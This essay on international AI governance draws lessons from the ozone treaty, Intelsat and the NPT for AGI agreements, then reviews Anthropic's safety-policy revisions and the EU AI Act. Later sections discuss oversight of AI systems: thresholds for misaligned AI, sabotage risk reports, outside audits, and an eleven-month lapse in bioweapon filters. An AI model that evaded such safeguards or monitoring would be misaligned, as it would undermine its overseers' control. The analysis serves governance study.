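In the ozone talks, the default was the prospect of American trade restrictions. After 1989, the protocol's limits on trade with non-members had a similar effect, because a country that stayed out could lose suppliers and customers. Foreword Reviews' review of *Fixing the Climate* describes laggards that faced shrinking markets and more regulation.

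### When the method works

De Búrca and colleagues hypothesize four conditions but have not tested them. Governments must be unable to write a complete set of rules and monitor compliance with it, since otherwise they would not need to experiment. They must still agree on basic principles. Companies and campaign groups must be closely involved, because they often know things that officials do not. In the 2013 version, the fourth condition is that the issue must not be "high politics", such as national security, which governments keep under their direct control. The 2014 article stresses instead that the method is likely to fail if reluctant parties hold vetoes and nobody can threaten them with a penalty default.

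Their failed cases illustrate the conditions. The International Labour Organization tried in the 1990s to simplify its standards and bring in outside groups, but employers and trade unions each had a veto and could not agree. At the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, the problem was too much agreement. Poor countries were supposed to write their own plans for reducing poverty, but officials were so sure they already knew the answer that they took little interest in local ideas, and participation became a formality.

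These exclusions also make the theory harder to test. De Búrca and colleagues call such cases "pseudo-experimentalist" and warn against counting their failures as evidence against the method. That is reasonable if observers can recognise them in advance, but if observers can apply the label only after an institution has failed, no failure could count against the theory.

### The critics and the replies

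*Experimentalist governance* (Eckert and Börzel, 2012) introduced a symposium on the theory, with a focus on the European Union. *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?* (Börzel, 2012) questions how far the idea differs from older ones, how common it is, how it affects policy, and whether it eases or worsens the EU's lack of democracy.

The doubt about novelty comes partly from the role of hierarchy. Börzel (2007), in *European Governance*, had already argued that the EU is governed largely by agreements negotiated in the "shadow of hierarchy", and that networks which systematically involve private parties are rare. Parties negotiate in that shadow when they know an authority may impose a rule if they fail to agree. If this threat explains their cooperation, reviewing one another's results may matter less than the theory implies. The ozone case gives the objection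 some force, since de Búrca and colleagues themselves call the threat of sanctions indispensable.

Their 2014 article suggests a reply. A penalty default is an outcome that none of the parties favours, so an authority can threaten to impose it without knowing the solution. The threat can also come from a powerful market or a consumer boycott, without any higher authority. This reply is fairly convincing for the ozone treaty. American officials could threaten to block imports, but they could not have told electronics companies how to clean circuit boards without CFCs.

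The evidence for the method's effects is weaker. *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis* (2016) argues that in many fields the EU kept setting broad goals and revising them in this way after the financial crisis. That helps to show how common the practice is, but not whether it produces better policy. De Búrca and colleagues say they are not evaluating the method's successes and failures, and they chose their main cases to illustrate it. It is also impossible to observe what would have happened in the 1990s with the same chemicals and companies under an ordinary treaty.

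Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, objects that judging the method's contribution to democracy requires paying more attention to elected representatives. De Búrca and colleagues reply that the method opens decisions to more people and makes officials justify their choices to one another, though they concede that this is not traditional representative democracy. Fossum's point applies to the ozone committees, whose unelected members in effect set the timetable for whole industries. Few people minded, perhaps because refrigerators work as well without CFCs. Voters might care much more about who decides which AI systems they can use.

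### Would the conditions hold for AI?

No government wanted a thinner ozone layer, and none could gain a military advantage by causing one. Rival AI developers and governments likewise share an interest in avoiding catastrophe, but many also want to be ahead, and they cannot all be ahead. De Búrca and colleagues name the control of nuclear weapons during the Cold War as the classic case that does not suit their method, because governments had to guess what their rivals would do and mistakes could do great harm. Competition over the most advanced AI has some of the same features. Most countries can, however, share the goal of making medical AI accurate.

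It is also unclear who could impose a penalty default. In the 1980s the United States had the market power and made the threat itself. Today it has the leading AI companies and prefers to shield them from regulation, so other countries would need a way to pressure the strongest party. A group that controlled the supply of advanced chips could deny them to countries that refused to join an agreement, but this would not work against a member that could make or buy enough chips without the others.

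Comparing results would also be harder for AI. A tonne of CFC-11 is the same everywhere, and atmospheric measurements provide a check on what governments report. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own models and have commercial and security reasons to keep it private, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's assessment. Outsiders can test public models, but they have no comparable way to detect a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

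The Montreal Protocol's schedule would be too slow for a fast AI transition unless it were shortened. A proposal takes six months to reach a meeting, and any resulting decision normally takes at least six more months to bind members. If technology advanced at ten times its ordinary speed, ten years' worth of change would occur during that one-year minimum, and forty years' worth would occur in the four years between expert assessments.

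Members of an AI agreement could shorten both waiting periods to a few weeks and keep the experts in permanent session. They could also copy the automatic cut, so that a limit would tighten on schedule unless a large majority voted to stop it. For instance, the required delay before a company uses a new model for research could grow from 14 days to 60. Such a clause works well for numerical limits, but it would not help with a danger that nobody had listed. That would need an amendment like the one that took more than two years after the London meeting. The negotiators could avoid this by defining the list broadly, but many governments would refuse to give a majority power over technologies that do not exist yet.

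The most important difference is the size of the failures. The first ozone targets were far too weak, and foam makers later broke the ban for years, yet the ozone layer should still recover over most of the world by about 2040. The 2014 article expresses doubt that experimentalism can thrive where inadequate responses do serious and irreversible harm. By that standard, rules for reporting AI incidents or checking medical software can be suitable for experimentalism, but a rule meant to prevent permanent loss of control cannot. Governments could still experiment with parts of that rule, such as how inspectors count chips or how quickly a company can shut down a model, while mistakes in those parts do little harm.

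## Intelsat: a temporary agreement with renegotiation scheduled in advance

The founders of Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, signed interim agreements in August 1964 and scheduled talks on permanent ones for 1969. Intelsat therefore began as a provisional agreement, one that the parties make for a limited time with its renegotiation or replacement already scheduled. The members of the Montreal Protocol instead kept their treaty and changed the numbers in it. GATT was also provisional, but it lasted 47 years, which nobody had planned.

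Intelsat came out of the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, recounts that two days after Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961, President Kennedy asked his aides how to win the race. They suggested a Moon landing and a global satellite system. The United States already led in communications satellites, and officials hoped to bring American broadcasts and telephone links to developing countries before those countries became communist. They also worried that the telephone company AT&T would build its own system that mainly served the busy routes between rich countries. In 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private company with a legal duty to build a global system together with other nations.

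The United States could have built the satellites alone. But it needed other countries to permit ground stations on their territory and agree to reserve radio frequencies, and imposing a system on them would have been poor propaganda.

### The interim terms

HMSO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members, mostly in western Europe. According to Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010), the agreement bound 11 of them immediately. Each member had a quota, which was its share of both the costs and the votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75, Japan 2 and the Vatican 0.05.

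Countries that joined later could receive at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent.

A simple majority was enough for routine decisions, so the United States could take those alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States also needed some European support. If members could not agree within 60 days on certain urgent matters, such as a budget or a launch for the first satellites, the number of additional votes needed fell to 8.5, so the Europeans could no longer block the decision. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. Comsat managed the system under the supervision of a committee of members.

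The agreement also set a timetable for reconsidering these arrangements. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements within a year of the global system starting operation, and no later than 1 January 1969. The United States then had three months to call a conference, and members would try to have the new arrangements in force by 1 January 1970. The new arrangements had to protect members' existing investments and let every member help decide general policy.

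The interim agreement had no expiry date. Under Article XV, it would stay in force until its replacement took effect, so if the talks failed, Comsat would go on managing the satellites and the United States would keep its majority.

### Why governments agreed so quickly

Members signed the temporary agreement only two years after the American law that created Comsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

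The American government was in a hurry because it wanted a victory in space and feared that new transatlantic cables would take the satellites' customers. It also kept the talks small by leaving out the United Nations, where the Soviet Union might cause delay and developing countries would want one vote each. Comsat would have preferred to bargain with each European government separately, but Chayes, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* (1964), told his superiors that this might be impossible. The Europeans were determined to negotiate as a group, which probably made the talks faster.

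The temporary terms also helped. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two phases. States first bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt, then have to enforce the one they chose. If they expect the deal to last, they have more reason to hold out for good terms. A poor deal harms a state much less over five years than over fifty, so the state has less reason to fight over the terms.

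Both sides also expected American power to decline. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", while the country had a monopoly on the rockets and the technology. It suggested that Europeans would want assurances about the final structure and might make them a condition of letting Comsat manage the interim system. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They accepted a weak position in 1964 in return for a promise of new talks when they expected to be stronger.

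The United States got control of the early decisions, which it cared about most. It used that control to choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and need simpler ground stations than the moving satellites AT&T preferred. That choice suited developing countries and the American military and would have been expensive to reverse.

### The renegotiation

The conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969. COMSAT's *About 400 Delegates, Observers Attend INTELSAT Conference* (1969) reported delegations from 63 of the 68 member countries. The first head of the American delegation thought one meeting would be enough. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the delegation, recalled that the negotiations took 27 months.

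*INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of internal US government papers written before the conference, in late 1968, concluded that other members would never accept a permanent American veto. The papers recommended giving up the veto only in exchange for something, such as a guarantee that Comsat would remain the manager for some years. The Europeans wanted to prevent even two or three large members from blocking a decision together.

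The officials also proposed that each government have one vote at the conference, because a demand for weighted votes would look like an attempt to dominate. In 1964 the founders had decided everything by consensus, but the officials doubted that this could work among 63 countries. They suggested requiring a two-thirds majority and giving any member that disliked the result the right to sell its share at a fair price.

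Japan and Australia put together a compromise in 1970, and members settled the remaining points in May 1971. The table compares the interim terms with the new ones in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971).

| Matter | Interim terms, from 1964 | Definitive terms, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |
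| American votes | 61 per cent at first, and always more than half | At most 40 per cent on the governing board |
| Investment shares | Set at the start and reduced to admit newcomers | Adjusted to each member's use of the satellites |
| Role of governments | A single committee with weighted votes | An additional assembly with one vote per country and a two-thirds rule |
| Regional satellite systems | Not allowed | Allowed after a review of the harm to Intelsat |

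Comsat gave up a great deal, and its chairman seemed to take it as a personal defeat. Washburn thought most of Comsat's managers saw the change as inevitable. More countries were joining every year, and their use of the satellites was growing faster than American use, so the company's share would have fallen anyway.

The clause on regional systems later proved useful to the United States, which had resisted it and wanted a single global system. After long arguments over whether to punish a country that ignored the assembly's findings, members decided against any penalty, and the American delegation accepted that others could build their own systems. In 1985 the American regulator approved private satellite systems that would compete with Intelsat, and Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead with them whatever the assembly found.

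Replacing the interim agreement was much slower than bringing it into force. The interim agreement took effect on the day it opened for signature, because it needed only two governments. The definitive one opened for signature in August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, when two-thirds of the members had accepted it. *Comsat Memoranda, 1969* (1969) reports that the founders had not specified how many members must sign before the new agreement replaced the old. The interim terms ran three years past their target, and the revision cycle took eight and a half years. If technology had advanced at ten times its ordinary speed, that period would have brought 85 years' worth of change.

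### Koremenos's model

In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos offers a general explanation of why states limit the length of their agreements. She considers states that expect to gain from an agreement but can learn how the gains will be divided only by trying it. If they sign for a limited term, they can see who benefits and then correct the division. Once they have learned enough, they may be willing to make the agreement permanent.

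In the simplest version, which a 2011 summary of the paper describes, two states choose between one two-period agreement and two one-period agreements with renegotiation in between. Both states dislike risk and start out knowing equally little. Renegotiating brings some loss, and so does breaking an agreement.

Suppose a treaty is worth 100 to two countries together in each period. They intend to share it equally, but one will get 80 and the other 20, and each is equally likely to get the 80. To represent their dislike of risk, let each country value a gain at its square root. The gamble is then worth (√80 + √20) / 2, or about 6.71. A guaranteed gain of 45 is worth the same, because √45 is also about 6.71. Each country would therefore give up as much as 5 to replace the gamble with a guaranteed 50.

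Under one long treaty, the unlucky country gets 20 in both periods. Under two short ones, the countries see the result of the first period and adjust the terms so that each gets 50 in the second. Renegotiating is worthwhile if it costs each country less than 5. The table shows how the answer changes with uncertainty if talks cost each country 3.

| Possible division | Certain gain worth as much as the gamble | Value of renegotiating, before costs | Renegotiate? |
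|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 36 | 49 | 1 | No |
| 80 and 20 | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| 90 and 10 | 40 | 10 | Yes |

A limited term is more attractive when uncertainty is greater, when talks cost less, and when the countries can see the treaty's effects more clearly. If a recession hits during the first period, they may be unable to tell how much of a loss came from the treaty. They would then pay 3 for talks with no better basis for dividing the gains than they had at the start. Koremenos calls this kind of interference "noise".

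Later evidence broadly supports the model. In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos tested a related version on a random sample of agreements and found that limited terms were more common where uncertainty was greater and less common where such terms had greater drawbacks. In *When Do States Renegotiate Investment Agreements?*, Haftel and Thompson (2018) argue that governments renegotiate investment treaties after learning about the treaties' legal and political consequences, for example when investors take them to arbitration.

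Learning can also end cooperation. In *Dynamics of Risky Agreements*, Bowen, Lammert and Levkun (2025) model an agreement that favours one of two parties. Neither party knows which one it favours, and either can leave at any time. A party leaves once it is sufficiently convinced that the agreement favours the other. In this model, vague rules can make an agreement last longer because they slow learning, while clear precedents can end it sooner. American complaints about the WTO's Appellate Body fit this pattern fairly well.

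Intelsat fits Koremenos's model imperfectly. In her model, the parties renegotiate to take account of what they have learned, and their bargaining power stays the same. But Intelsat's members scheduled a renegotiation largely because they expected bargaining power to change.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term

Koremenos's own main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the 1960s governments did not know which countries would join, how the treaty would affect their security, or whether it would hold back their civilian nuclear industries. Some feared it would obstruct European integration. The United States wanted a permanent treaty, but its European allies resisted. The compromise was a 25-year term from 1970, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members also met every five years to review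 how it was working.

As Koremenos's model predicts, experience settled some of these doubts. The fear about European integration proved groundless, and by 1995 the European allies had dropped their opposition to a permanent treaty, according to *Networked Nonproliferation*. Opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Some governments had claimed that the treaty would expire automatically in 1995. *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (Graham, 1989) argued against this, citing the treaty's wording and negotiating history.

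In May 1995 members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a formal vote. They could instead have chosen a rolling extension, a series of fixed periods. In the "green-light" version, they would have had to vote for each new period, while in the "red-light" version each would have begun automatically unless a majority voted to stop.

Members made the agreement permanent after trying it and learning from it, but they did not renegotiate how it divided the gains. They left the text unchanged, including the privileged position of the five recognised nuclear powers, each of which can veto an amendment. Members without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to make each renewal depend on progress towards disarmament. It is hard to say how much they lost, since they might never have dared to let the treaty end. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) describes a series of blows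 to the regime since 1995 but criticises predictions of its collapse for ignoring research on why countries give up nuclear weapons.

### Proposals to copy Intelsat for AI

Hadshar and MacAskill suggest Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. They think a commercial organisation is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project or CERN, which earlier proposals used, because people will probably use AGI mainly for business. A small group of allies could start quickly under interim terms. Weighted votes would give the United States the most influence, and special majorities would give the other members some.

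Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge large differences between Intelsat and an international AGI project. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so the United States may be less willing to share it. Private companies also own most of the technology. But the United States depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, since a Taiwanese company makes the most advanced chips and a Dutch one makes machines needed to produce them. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but it may also make them hold out for longer. They do not claim that an international project is desirable.

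MacAskill (2026) gives more detail in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, though he calls the proposal a work in progress. A few democratic countries would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, close to the minimum share it was guaranteed in the early Intelsat. Members would forbid training the most advanced models outside the project. The proposal is meant to avoid locking in major decisions and to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

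*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes instead that private companies go on developing AGI while people and governments around the world buy shares in them, under stronger corporate rules and protection against expropriation. The paper argues that this is more practical than copying Intelsat, especially if AGI is near. It would need fewer new institutions, but foreign shareholders would still depend on the host government to respect their rights after AGI had made that government much more powerful.

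### What if the leader grows stronger?

The founders of Intelsat expected the leading member to become weaker before the renegotiation, but the leader in AI may become much stronger. Hadshar and MacAskill recognise that the United States may be less willing to exchange early control for later concessions if its dominance is growing. More seriously, it might agree, use the interim period to pull ahead, and then refuse to renegotiate. Its partners would be stuck with terms they had accepted only because they were temporary, which is a form of lock-in.

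An automatic expiry date for the interim terms gives the leader of a joint project a reason to accept new terms only if it would earn less alone. Suppose an AI project is worth 100 a year, of which the leader gets 60 and its partners 40, and the partners want an equal split when the interim term ends. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, the leader can keep its 60 by refusing. If the old terms expire and the leader could earn only 45 alone, it should prefer an equal split to no agreement. But if it can now earn 90 alone, it will reject an equal split whether or not the old terms expire. It may even leave before the expiry date, as Intelsat's members could on three months' notice.

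An expiry date therefore helps only while the leader still needs its partners. The Intelsat agreement had no expiry date, yet the United States gave up its majority, partly because it needed other countries to use the system and build ground stations, and partly because it wanted their goodwill. These needs seem to have protected the partners better than the wording of the agreement did.

An expiry date can also do harm, because any safety limits in the agreement would lapse just when the parties are quarrelling. Negotiators could avoid this by letting only the division of votes and profits expire. Inspections and limits on training would then continue until a large majority ended them, as in a red-light extension.

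Another remedy is to fix the later voting shares at the start. The leader might begin with 60 per cent of the votes, then drop to 50 after one year and 40 after two. The reductions would take effect without further agreement, just as the first cuts under the Montreal Protocol needed no further vote. A formula based on use, like the one in Intelsat's definitive agreement, would work less well by itself. Intelsat's formula reduced the American share because other countries' use was growing faster, but a similar formula would give an AI leader more votes as it pulled ahead, unless its share were capped at 40 per cent, as in Intelsat.

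The dates are harder to choose for an AI agreement, because nobody knows when AI capabilities will jump. The interim Intelsat agreement combined a date with an event, since the committee's deadline depended partly on when the global system began to work. It also required a special conference if members' contributions were going to exceed $300 million. An AI agreement could require a conference when a model passes a specified test of its ability to do AI research, with a fixed date in case no model does. But members might have only weeks to negotiate after such a test, while Intelsat's members took 27 months, so they would do better to agree in advance on the terms that would apply if the talks failed.

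If the leader's own staff ran every data centre, the leader could ignore a lost vote and carry on, however well the schedule of votes was designed. MacAskill's proposal therefore includes shared control over computing power and the model's weights. If several countries each held part of what was needed to run the system, a leader that wanted to break the agreement would first have to win over or coerce the others. The partners would have to insist on shared control in the interim agreement, because by the scheduled renegotiation the leader might no longer need anything from them.

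## AI safety rules revised while the technology changes

Intelsat's members took eight and a half years to replace their interim terms. Some AI rules change much faster. Anthropic has revised its main safety policy eight times since September 2023, and the European Union's AI Act lets officials change parts of it without a new law. These rules are an early test of whether people can learn even roughly as fast as the technology changes.

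Revising a rule does not prove that anyone has learned, because a company in a race also has reasons to weaken a rule that works. Suppose a restaurant's cooks must check the fridge temperature every hour, and the manager changes this to every four hours. The manager may have found that the fridge warms up too slowly for hourly checks to matter, or may just be short of staff. The new rule is the same either way. Four kinds of evidence help to tell learning from retreat:

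1. Somebody recorded what was wrong with the old rule.
2. They published the evidence.
3. An outsider with no stake in the answer examined it.
4. The new rule addresses the recorded fault.

Loosening a rule is not necessarily a retreat, because people may have learned that it was too strict. People often discover a rule's flaws only when they first have to apply it, so timing is a poor guide to whether a change is a retreat, even though a change just before the rule starts to bind looks suspicious.

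### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then promises. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable.

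The table lists the revisions, using the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Main change | Anthropic's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Teams were rushing tests, and fixed methods became outdated | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels | Mixed |
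| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Theft by staff adds little risk at this level | Loosened |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; regular public risk reports | One company cannot keep the overall risk low | Loosened, with more disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Clarified |
| 3.2, April 2026 | An oversight trust can demand outside reviews | None given | Tightened |
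| 3.3, May 2026 | A higher threshold for novel weapons | A closer match to the feared threat | Loosened |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A narrower threshold for AI research; disclosure of redactions | The threshold was hard to define | Mixed |

The average version lasted a little over four months, while the early revisions of the Montreal Protocol took more than two years each.

When Anthropic first revised its 2023 policy, its public log listed four ways the company had fallen short of it (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and others could not establish the safety margin that the policy required. Staff had replaced some specified tasks with better ones, though the policy arguably required a formal update first. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much more dangerous.

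The new version addressed these faults, but it addressed two of the four by relaxing the requirement Anthropic had missed. The company doubled the interval between tests and dropped the fixed safety margin, which nobody knew how to measure. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from the time, accepts that exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance. It objects to letting the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the vaguer safeguards are good enough, and asks for strong outside auditing.

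The 2025 revisions are harder to defend as learning. In March, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define tests for the next safety level by the time it had a model at the current one. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May that the company had released Claude Opus 4 without keeping the promise. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but the article later clarified that it was discussed in a marked-up document and not highlighted on the page that listed the versions.

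On 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into operation, it narrowed the security standard it was about to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state from the threats it covered, and the change extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was many people bypassing a model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing the model. That may well be right, but the company recorded no failure of the old standard and named no outsider who had checked its reasoning.

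### The rewrite of 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, gives the company's two main reasons. The first is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers might take the lead. The second is that because crossing a threshold could force a pause, the company had an incentive not to admit that it had crossed one.

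The old promise was weaker than many readers believed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of the policy's first two and a half years when it announced the rewrite. The policy had pushed its staff to build better filters against weapons requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than expected. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory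 trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised a risk report every three to six months. It turned its most demanding future safeguards, such as security against theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also thinks it is better to break a commitment openly than silently later.

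The rewrite meets the first test of learning, because Anthropic correctly saw that a single company cannot safely promise to stop while its rivals continue. It only partly meets the fourth, because withdrawing the promise makes the policy more honest but leaves the danger that the promise was meant to reduce. Anthropic would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety case, but it cannot arrange this alone.

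Two changes to thresholds look more like retreat. The old policy required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned AI if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher. On 10 February 2026 the company wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic had by then published a sabotage risk report for its latest model anyway, so the public mainly lost the company's obligation to provide such an account at the lower threshold.

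In May Anthropic raised its threshold for novel weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In August Anthropic reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it also meant that the company did not have to say its models had met the old threshold.

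### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic now treats AI research as dramatically accelerated if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, and if automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make each unit three times as effective, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so meeting the threshold would require roughly an 81-fold gain in one year, which would take more than doubling each researcher's productivity.

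Outside criticism seems to have improved Anthropic's evidence about the risk from automated research. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic called this risk very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found it inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but recommended leading indicators, which would give earlier warning. Anthropic used such indicators in its August report and concluded from them that research had sped up by less than a factor of two.

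METR could read a private version of that report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave Anthropic's central estimate as just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

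*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filings to show how the company's position changed as it prepared to sell shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had concluded on 6 November that the company seemed to have met the threshold already.

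This sequence comes closest to meeting all four tests. An outsider identified weak evidence, the company's next report used better evidence, and the outsider then found the public summary too reassuring. But the November filing does not show that METR's criticism changed the company's position. The public also cannot check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment included forecasts for future models.

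The terms of outside review still vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it did not remove anything. Under version 3.4, the company must obtain an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the report's redactions would prevent a reader from judging the risk. Anthropic's leaders, board or oversight trust decide whether the redactions are that serious.

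Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to plans such as keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development, doing ambitious security research and systematically testing its models' behaviour, but it does not require the company to stop development. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" in the November filing, and version 3.4 was still the current policy on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026). By then the company had delayed its next training run. It had also paused general releases of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

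Voluntary goals have also sometimes produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its weapons filters. Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

### Eleven months without filters

In the most serious known failure, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. Nobody had thought to check those platforms. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so no reviewer received a warning.

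When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had one of its models search every message people had sent on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from the company's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse. The company then corrected its February report, raising its rating of the risk at that time from very low to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about.

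This is good evidence of learning, because Anthropic recorded the error, published it and changed a conclusion that had favoured the company. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of these reports, credits the company in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Outside checking was weaker. In April the oversight trust gained the power to demand an external review, but it had not used it by August. Anthropic did ask a Claude model to review its draft account of the risk from misaligned AI. The model called the account candid but said part of it was more reassuring than the evidence supported. Despite this criticism, the review was not independent, because Claude is Anthropic's own product.

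### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act took effect in August 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. The first draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, which came out while legislators were still negotiating. The legislators added rules for these models and gave officials several ways to change the Act's rules later without repeating the whole legislative process.

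One way to revise the rules is the delegated act, which lets the Commission amend specified parts of a law. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend this period by three more months. The Commission can use this power to add to the list of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

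The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. Any fixed threshold will become outdated, since better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The Commission may therefore change the threshold. It may also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

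The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts led the drafting of the code, which was finished in July 2025, two months late but three weeks before the duties it covers began. Officials can have the code revised without amending the Act. Companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did.

The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. National authorities must also set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under supervision. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith does not risk a fine under the Act. The authorities must report annually on incidents and lessons, including any reason to revise the Act. As written, this is close to experimentalist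 governance, because lessons from local trials inform changes to a common rule.

The largest change so far has been to delay most rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed that the rules would apply from December 2027 for most of these uses, and from August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, a few months after users of the chatbot Grok produced such images in large numbers.

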